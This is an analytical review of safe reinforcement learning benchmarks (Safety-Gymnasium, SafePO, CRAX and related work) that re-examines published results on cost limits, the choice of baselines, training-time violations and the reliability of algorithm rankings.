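SafePO has the highest reward-to-cost ratio in every row, but this ratio is an odd score for a constrained problem. Once the cost is below the limit, reducing it further has no benefit, yet it raises the ratio. A policy with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 scores 5, while one with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.9 scores 1, although both are within the limit and the second does the task better. The ratio can also rank an unsafe policy above a safe one. A reward of 1.0 at a cost of 2.0, which is over the limit, scores 0.50, while a reward of 0.4 at a cost of 0.9 scores 0.44.

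The TRPO-Lag results are an example of this. SafePO's version stayed within the limit on five of the ten tasks and the RL-Safety-Algorithms version on eight, but SafePO has the higher ratio because it earned more reward. For PPO-Lag, OpenAI's code met the limit on all four navigation tasks and SafePO's on only two. SafePO's advantage came from the Velocity tasks, especially Humanoid, where it earned 0.72 of PPO's reward and the older code 0.07. CPO shows the clearest improvement. SafePO's version met the limit on six tasks, compared with three for OpenAI's code and five for RL-Safety-Algorithms. The comparison is good evidence that SafePO's algorithms work, but weaker evidence that they are safer than the older versions.

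### The experiments

The main experiments cover 54 environments. Forty are navigation tasks, which combine each of five robots with Goal, Button, Push and Circle at levels 1 and 2. The other 14 are Velocity tasks, six single-agent and eight multi-agent. The cost limit is 25 throughout, and each score is an average over ten evaluation runs and several random seeds. The tables include results for 13 algorithms but not for PG, NPG or TRPO.

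Ji and colleagues list one group of settings for each algorithm, apart from larger networks for Ant and Doggo. The results therefore show how well those settings work across many tasks, and careful tuning might change the ranking of the algorithms. The tables also give averages without any measure of spread. A cost of 24.9 counts as safe and 25.2 as a violation, even though chance could easily account for the difference.

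On the single-agent Velocity tasks, PPO-Lag had 98% less cost and 45% less reward than PPO. Much of the lost reward was probably unavoidable, since the speed limits are half of PPO's top speed. The other constrained algorithms had similar results. Ji and colleagues write that all of them kept average costs within the cost limit, which is true of each algorithm's average over the six tasks. Of the 48 individual results, 44 are within the limit. The largest violation is TRPO-Lag's cost of 59.85 with Humanoid.

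Navigation was much harder. Only 141 of the 320 results, from eight constrained algorithms on 40 tasks, are within the cost limit, and some of these come from robots that did almost nothing useful. On level 1 of Goal with Doggo, PPO-Lag had a normalised cost of 0.00 and a normalised reward of 0.05. Its unnormalised reward was 2.00, while PPO's was 43.10, which shows that the robot could learn to walk to goals. At level 2, all eight constrained algorithms met the cost limit, but none got a reward above 0.28, compared with PPO's 42.04, so their costs alone would make them look successful.

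Constrained algorithms struggled at level 2 of Goal even with Point, the simplest robot. Only FOCOPS stayed within the limit, and its return was 2.71, compared with PPO's 26.43.

### PPO as a yardstick

Normalised reward uses PPO's return as a natural maximum, but constrained algorithms sometimes exceed it. On level 1 of Circle with Point, TRPO-Lag earned 1.67 times as much as PPO, although it broke the cost limit. At level 2 it earned 82.62 against PPO's 54.39 and kept its cost to 6.63. An agent that ignores cost can follow any policy, including TRPO-Lag's, so PPO's lower return means it had not learned the task well. A normalised reward of 0.86 on such a task may therefore be far from the best safe result.

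Push has a different problem, which is PPO's low return. On level 1 with Point, PPO earned only 0.82, and dividing by that turns RCPO's modest return of 4.35 into a normalised reward of 5.30. SafePO already includes TRPO, and reporting its results would have given readers a second baseline.

### Recounting the navigation results

Ji and colleagues conclude that PID control improves safety over the ordinary Lagrangian method, and that CPO's cost oscillates less than PPO-Lag's. Counting the final policies in their tables gives a different impression. The third column counts only level-1 tasks on which the algorithm met the limit and earned at least half of PPO's reward.

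| Algorithm | Within limit, level 1 (of 20) | Also earned half of PPO's reward | Within limit, level 2 (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| CUP | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| CPPO-PID | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| PCPO | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| TRPO-Lag | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| CPO | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| RCPO | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 2 | 9 |

PPO-Lag met the cost limit more often than either CPPO-PID or CPO at both levels. It still leads at level 1 if costs up to 10% over the limit count as safe, with 14 safe tasks to CPPO-PID's 11 and CPO's 10. But on six of those 14 tasks, PPO-Lag earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward. TRPO-Lag has the most results that are both safe and reasonably successful, though its lead over RCPO, five tasks to four, is too small to mean much.

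The disagreement arises because the paper bases its claims about stability on behaviour during training. Its bar chart sorts training costs into bands from strongly safe to strongly unsafe. PPO-Lag spent more time at both extremes, CPO stayed closer to the limit, and CPPO-PID entered the strongly unsafe band less often than PPO-Lag. A steady algorithm can still violate the limit if, for example, its cost stays at 30, while one that alternates between 5 and 40 averages 22.5 and meets it. SafePO's documentation explains this trade-off more clearly than the paper, describing CPO as more stable but more prone to violations, and PPO-Lag as more erratic but better at respecting the constraint.

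PID control could therefore reduce dangerous swings during training and still produce fewer final policies within the limit. Its poor final results may also come from the choice of settings, since the experiments do not separate the effect of PID control from the effect of its settings. Stooke and colleagues used proportional strengths of 0.25 and 1 in their main tests, while SafePO uses 0.1, and Ji and colleagues warn that a low value makes the penalty respond slowly.

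The paper's appendix also concludes that second-order algorithms, which use information about curvature as well as gradients, earn similar rewards to first-order algorithms on navigation tasks with fewer violations. The tables do not support the claim about violations. The four second-order algorithms (TRPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO and PCPO) met the limit in 67 of 160 navigation results, compared with 74 of 160 for the four first-order algorithms. At level 1, however, 13 of the second-order results both met the limit and earned at least half of PPO's reward, compared with 8 of the first-order results.

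Some of the researchers were testing their own algorithms. Jiaming Ji, the first author of the Safety-Gymnasium paper, co-wrote CUP, and Yaodong Yang, its corresponding author, co-wrote MACPO. The results do not obviously favour either algorithm.

### Multi-agent results

The multi-agent experiments compare MAPPO-Lag and MACPO with two algorithms that ignore cost. In the paper's normalised table, all seven MAPPO-Lag results are within the cost limit. With HalfCheetah divided between two controllers, for example, MAPPO-Lag had a normalised reward of 0.35 and a normalised cost of 0.01. MACPO had a higher reward, 0.49, but its cost of 1.28 exceeded the limit. MAPPO-Lag incurred almost none of the cost the limit allowed, so it may have been more cautious than necessary.

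The normalised table leaves out the eighth task, Swimmer. In the full table, MAPPO-Lag had a cost of 59.73 on Swimmer, more than twice the limit. MACPO kept its cost to 20.83 but had a return of −4.02, so neither algorithm solved the task safely. Across all eight tasks, MAPPO-Lag met the limit on seven and MACPO on four.

### Costs during training

All these tables describe policies after training. They omit the cost rate, which Safety Gym used to count unsafe events throughout training, so they show little about safe exploration. The bar chart of training costs comes closest to measuring it, but it groups the costs into bands and gives no total. Stooke and colleagues had already used a suitable measure in 2020, adding up the amount by which the cost exceeded the limit at each round of training.

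The omission matters because PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO begin with almost no penalty. They start $\lambda$ at 0.001 and adjust it with the optimiser Adam. While the errors keep the same sign, Adam moves a value by roughly its learning rate, here 0.035, at each update. At that speed $\lambda$ takes about 29 updates to reach 1. With one update per batch of 20,000 steps, the agent trains for more than half a million steps before cost weighs as heavily as reward. Ji and colleagues note that a higher starting value makes exploration safer but can prevent the agent from completing the task. Readers cannot tell from their tables how many unsafe events a different starting value would have avoided. SafePO logs the cost of training episodes, so its users can calculate the cost rate themselves.

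## Uptake and tests by other researchers

By July 2026, 571 GitHub users had starred Safety-Gymnasium and 81 had made their own copies, according to the PKU-Alignment page. SafePO had 415 stars and 61 copies. Safety-Gymnasium had gained about a quarter more stars since May 2025, when it had 452. Its PyPI package had 93,769 downloads by June 2026, including 2,746 in the previous 30 days.

These figures are weak evidence of research use, and neither shows how many published results depend on the benchmark. People often star software as a bookmark and never run it. The download count includes installs by automated tests, which may reinstall the package whenever a programmer changes some code, so one busy project can add hundreds of downloads.

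### Releases and versions

Ji and colleagues published the latest release, version 1.2.1, on 24 August 2023, before they presented the benchmark at NeurIPS. They were still changing the code in February 2025, but the package on PyPI is still the 2023 release. As of May 2025, the last change to SafePO was on 20 March 2024.

Several releases changed the tasks. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, version 0.2.0 introduced the second set of Velocity tasks, with new speed limits. Version 1.1.0 made the settings of the camera-based Building tasks more realistic and added FormulaOne. Version 1.2.0 changed the multi-agent environments so that separate agents interact. Scores from before and after these changes may not be comparable. The 2023 experiments did not include the Building tasks, so the revisions in version 1.1.0 probably do not affect the main published results.

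In the three months to June 2026, about 90% of Safety-Gymnasium downloads were of version 1.0.0 or earlier, which lack the changes made in 1.1.0 and 1.2.0. A test version that predates the new speed limits accounted for 4.6%. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers name the package version as well as the task.

### OmniSafe and SafeOR-Gym

PKU-Alignment also maintains OmniSafe, which had about 1,100 stars in July 2026, more than Safety-Gymnasium and SafePO combined. Its README describes it as infrastructure for speeding up safe RL research. OmniSafe builds its algorithms from shared modules, whereas SafePO's files are largely self-contained. It also includes off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience collected by earlier policies, while all 16 algorithms in SafePO train on fresh experience.

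Other researchers have used Safety-Gymnasium to produce datasets for offline safe RL, in which an agent learns from recorded experience without acting in the environment. DSRL is a collection of 38 such datasets from Safety-Gymnasium and two other simulators. Offline training avoids new accidents, although the agents that produced the data may have had many.

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to industrial planning. Its nine tasks include scheduling power plants, managing stock across a supply chain and timing the maintenance of compressors. Each task returns a cost separately from the reward, and fewer than 50 lines of code connect the tasks to OmniSafe.

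Most of these tasks are deterministic, so an optimisation program can calculate the highest reward that any policy could earn without breaking a constraint. Safety-Gymnasium has no such optimum for comparison and uses PPO's return instead. In five of eight test cases, at least one algorithm came within 35% of the best possible reward and kept its cost below 25. TRPO-Lag met the cost limit most often, in five cases. No algorithm succeeded on the blending task or the two chemical-production scheduling tasks. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that training is unstable on these tasks because a small change in an action can suddenly make a plan infeasible.

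SafeOR-Gym also uses Safety-Gymnasium's cost limit of 25, but a total of 25 does not correspond to 25 unsafe steps there. Its cost is the sum of penalties of various kinds and sizes, such as those for overfilled stores or unbalanced power networks.

### Filtering out unsafe actions

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, used Safety-Gymnasium to test a method that needs no cost limit. A safety filter checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any action that could lead to failure:

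$$\phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \\ \text{some } a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions after which the robot can still avoid failure indefinitely. The agent trains as if the filter were part of the environment.

Oh and colleagues prove that if such a filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones, it does not limit how well an agent can eventually perform. Many researchers had assumed that it would. The best policy with the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails, because every safe action is still available. The proof assumes that the robot starts in a state from which it can stay safe.

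The experiments tested approximate filters on the Car robot in modified versions of Goal and Circle. In Goal, for example, the target and four pillars stayed in fixed positions. One filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check whether a fallback policy could still bring the car almost to a stop. With this filter, the car had no safety violations in five training runs on each task. Its return matched or exceeded those of CPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm. A second filter, which used a neural network to estimate safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or SAC.

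The figure of zero covers only violations during task training. The fallback policy had already trained for 2 million steps, 20 times as long as the main comparison on Goal, so the system did not explore safely from the start. The look-ahead filter also needs a simulator that predicts the robot's movements, which is easy to provide in Safety-Gymnasium but much harder for a physical robot.

CPO's poor results in the main comparison may partly reflect the short training time. With SafePO's default batch of 20,000 steps, CPO makes only five updates in the 100,000 steps of the Goal comparison. When Oh and colleagues trained it for longer, its return on Goal eventually matched the others'.

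### The case for a limit of zero

A policy can meet an expected-cost limit and still occasionally fail catastrophically, so Oh and colleagues require failures to have zero probability. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) object in more detail to Safety-Gymnasium's usual limit of 25. They argue that if a cost represents a robot hitting a person, no collision is acceptable, yet this limit permits them.

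They also argue that a positive limit confuses the definition of safety with a setting of the algorithm. The cost an agent must incur to learn depends on the task, the algorithm and the neural network. They put it at around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on Push with Point and well below 1 on the Velocity and Circle tasks. A researcher who adjusts the limit until training works is choosing it to suit the algorithm rather than the level of risk the application can tolerate.

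They instead require that the probability of any unsafe event be zero. Costs cannot be negative, so this is the same as setting the expected-cost limit to zero. Existing algorithms handle that limit badly. In the Lagrangian method, the penalty weight $\lambda$ can never decrease, because cost cannot fall below the limit. In CPO, most updates may reduce cost and ignore reward.

Wagner and colleagues propose SB-TRPO, which asks each update to make only part of the possible reduction in cost:

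$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\bigr)$$

Here $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost within the trust region, and the researcher chooses the fraction $\beta$. If the current cost is 60, the lowest reachable cost is 40 and $\beta$ is 0.75, the update must bring the cost down to 45 and can use the remaining freedom to improve reward. The practical version approximates this by mixing the update that most improves reward with the one that most reduces cost.

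Researchers compared SB-TRPO with ten earlier algorithms on seven tasks, including level 2 of Circle, Push and Goal. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps with five seeds, and the earlier algorithms had a cost limit of zero. In the table, "safe episodes" is the share of episodes with no cost. "Safe reward" is the average return over all episodes, counting any episode with a violation as zero.

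| Algorithm | Safe episodes, Circle (Car) | Safe reward, Circle (Car) | Safe episodes, Goal (Point) | Safe reward, Goal (Point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 | 68% | 1.6 |
| PPO-Lag | 86% | 7.5 | 47% | 1.3 |
| TRPO-Lag | 81% | 11 | 79% | 0.09 |
| RCPO | 90% | 10 | 85% | −0.01 |
| CPPO-PID | 91% | 0.96 | 81% | −1.8 |
| CPO | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | −1.3 |
| PCPO | 89% | 11 | 81% | −1.3 |
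| FOCOPS | 96% | 8.1 | 34% | 2.2 |
| CUP | 75% | 7.1 | 15% | 0.95 |

On Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned far more reward. On Goal, every algorithm with more than 80% safe episodes had a negative safe reward, which usually means the robot ended up further from its target. SB-TRPO made some progress toward the target but had a violation in about a third of its episodes. Its ordinary return was 2.4, while PPO earned 26.43 on this task in the 2023 experiments.

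SB-TRPO's average cost on Goal was 18, so the policy would count as safe under the usual limit of 25. But 68% of episodes had no cost, so the other 32% averaged about 56. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the hazards represent.

Wagner and colleagues also raised the cost limit to 15 for four of the earlier algorithms. On Velocity with Swimmer, CPO's share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%. On Circle with Car, TRPO-Lag's share fell from 81% to 44%. This confirms that algorithms use whatever cost they are allowed. It is weaker evidence that the extra cost brings little reward, because safe reward excludes all reward from episodes with a violation.

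Defenders of the benchmark can reply that users choose the cost limit. Wagner and colleagues set it to zero with SafePO's `--cost-limit 0` option, without changing the tasks. Wagner and colleagues also accept that expected-cost limits suit wear and the use of resources, such as a robot's battery. The objection therefore applies most strongly to reporting results at a cost limit of 25 without saying what the cost represents.

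SB-TRPO also requires researchers to tune the balance between safety and reward, although its stated goal is zero violations. In theory, any $\beta$ below 1 leads to the best zero-cost policy in a finite problem, if one exists. In the experiments, however, a higher $\beta$ gave more safety and less reward.

### Faster tests with CRAX

Testing an algorithm thoroughly takes many training runs, and Safety-Gymnasium simulates most of its tasks on CPUs. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs this kind of benchmark on GPUs using MJX, a version of the MuJoCo simulator that runs thousands of environments at once. Tomilin and colleagues advertise training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks, and in direct tests on three tasks, CRAX's peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few environments, but it levelled off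 at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, while CRAX reached about a million on two of the tasks. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one GPU, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the same experiments would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Its navigation and Velocity tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, but Tomilin and colleagues made the navigation tasks harder, so scores on those are not comparable. They checked whether results match on one task, Velocity with Ant, where both benchmarks use the same speed limit. After 2 million steps, PPO-Lag had a return of nearly 3,000 and a cost of around 25 in both. It reached that return after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The PPO implementations and the way the simulators handle contact also differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to the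 new simulator alone.

The main experiments compared PPO with seven safe RL methods. Each run lasted 500 million steps, 50 times as long as in the 2019 experiments with Point. Each result is an average over ten seeds. The limit was again 25. The last column gives the number of tasks on which a method earned the highest reward among the methods that met the limit.

| Method | How it handles cost | Within limit (of 24) | Best safe reward |
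|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | Adjustable penalty | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Constrained update, then projection | 20 | 6 |
| CPPO-PID | Penalty with a PID controller | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while cost is too high | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO | Alternates between improving reward and reducing cost | 14 | 3 |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining cost allowance | 6 | 1 |

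No method was best on every task. PPO met the safety limit on three tasks, and on two of them it had the highest reward of any method that stayed within it. FOCOPS did well on Goal and Push but barely learned to walk. PPO-Lag was reliable, though its reward was often low.

PPOCost's results support the old argument against fixed penalties. It used the same penalty weight on every task. That weight was needlessly strict for Velocity with Humanoid, where the level-1 cost was 1.0, and far too weak for Push with Point, where it was 150.8.

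### Comparison with the 2023 findings

CRAX reports better results for navigation. On level 1 of Goal with Point, PPO-Lag earned a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, compared with PPO's 36.6 at a cost of 100.4. Its reward was only 6% lower than PPO's, as one would expect if the robot had learned to make short detours around hazards. On Velocity with Humanoid, where safety requires moving more slowly, its reward was 55% lower. The poor navigation results of 2023 may therefore partly reflect short training or unsuitable settings. The comparison is indirect, because CRAX's hazards are laid out differently and some of its costs increase as the robot moves deeper into a hazard.

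At level 2 of the same task, FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 while staying within the limit, compared with 30.0 for PPO. This is further evidence against treating PPO's return as the maximum possible reward.

The results also help to settle the question of PID control, which seems to make training safer without making much difference to the final policy. During training, CPPO-PID violated the limit less than PPO-Lag on every level-1 task where either violated it. As in 2023, PPO-Lag's final policies met the limit more often than CPPO-PID's, but CPPO-PID's highest final cost was only 26.5, so the difference is tiny.

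Tomilin and colleagues measured violations during training as follows:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\bigl(\hat{C}(t) - d,\ 0\bigr)\,dt$$

$\hat{C}(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ training steps, $d$ is the limit, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$. A value of 0.5 means that the excess cost, averaged over training, was half the limit. Unlike in Safety Gym's cost rate, safe periods cannot cancel out unsafe ones.

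They applied the measure to PPO-Lag, CPPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS. P3O learned fastest on average but had the most violations on seven of the eight level-1 tasks. On Velocity with Humanoid, its average excess over the limit was larger than the limit itself, although its final policy was safe. On two other level-1 tasks, even PPO finished within the limit, so meeting the limit on those tasks is not evidence that a safety method works.

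The number of seeds also matters. Tomilin and colleagues ran every method 20 times on the level-1 tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for different numbers of runs. On average, the margin of error was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Adding more seeds reduced it only slowly, and on the hardest tasks it was still around 30% with 20. On two tasks, three runs happened to agree and gave a misleadingly narrow interval. This is a further reason to discount small differences in the 2023 tables.

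Rankings can also depend on settings unrelated to safety. PPO's clipping setting limits how much each update can gain by changing an action's probability. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lag's reward on Push rose from 25.3 to 81.2 while its cost stayed near 25. FOCOPS earned 50.3 with its standard settings, so the change moved PPO-Lag from below FOCOPS to above it. The 2023 ranking may also depend on the settings that Ji and colleagues chose.

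Learning from camera images remains difficult. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, PPO-Lag, P3O and FOCOPS on images of 64 by 64 pixels. On the Goal, Push and Circle tasks with the Point robot, all four earned less reward than they did with lidar and other direct readings, and the constrained methods did not reliably stay within the safety limit. On the other five tasks, none of the four learned a useful policy. Since PPO ignores the constraint, the constraint cannot be the only obstacle.
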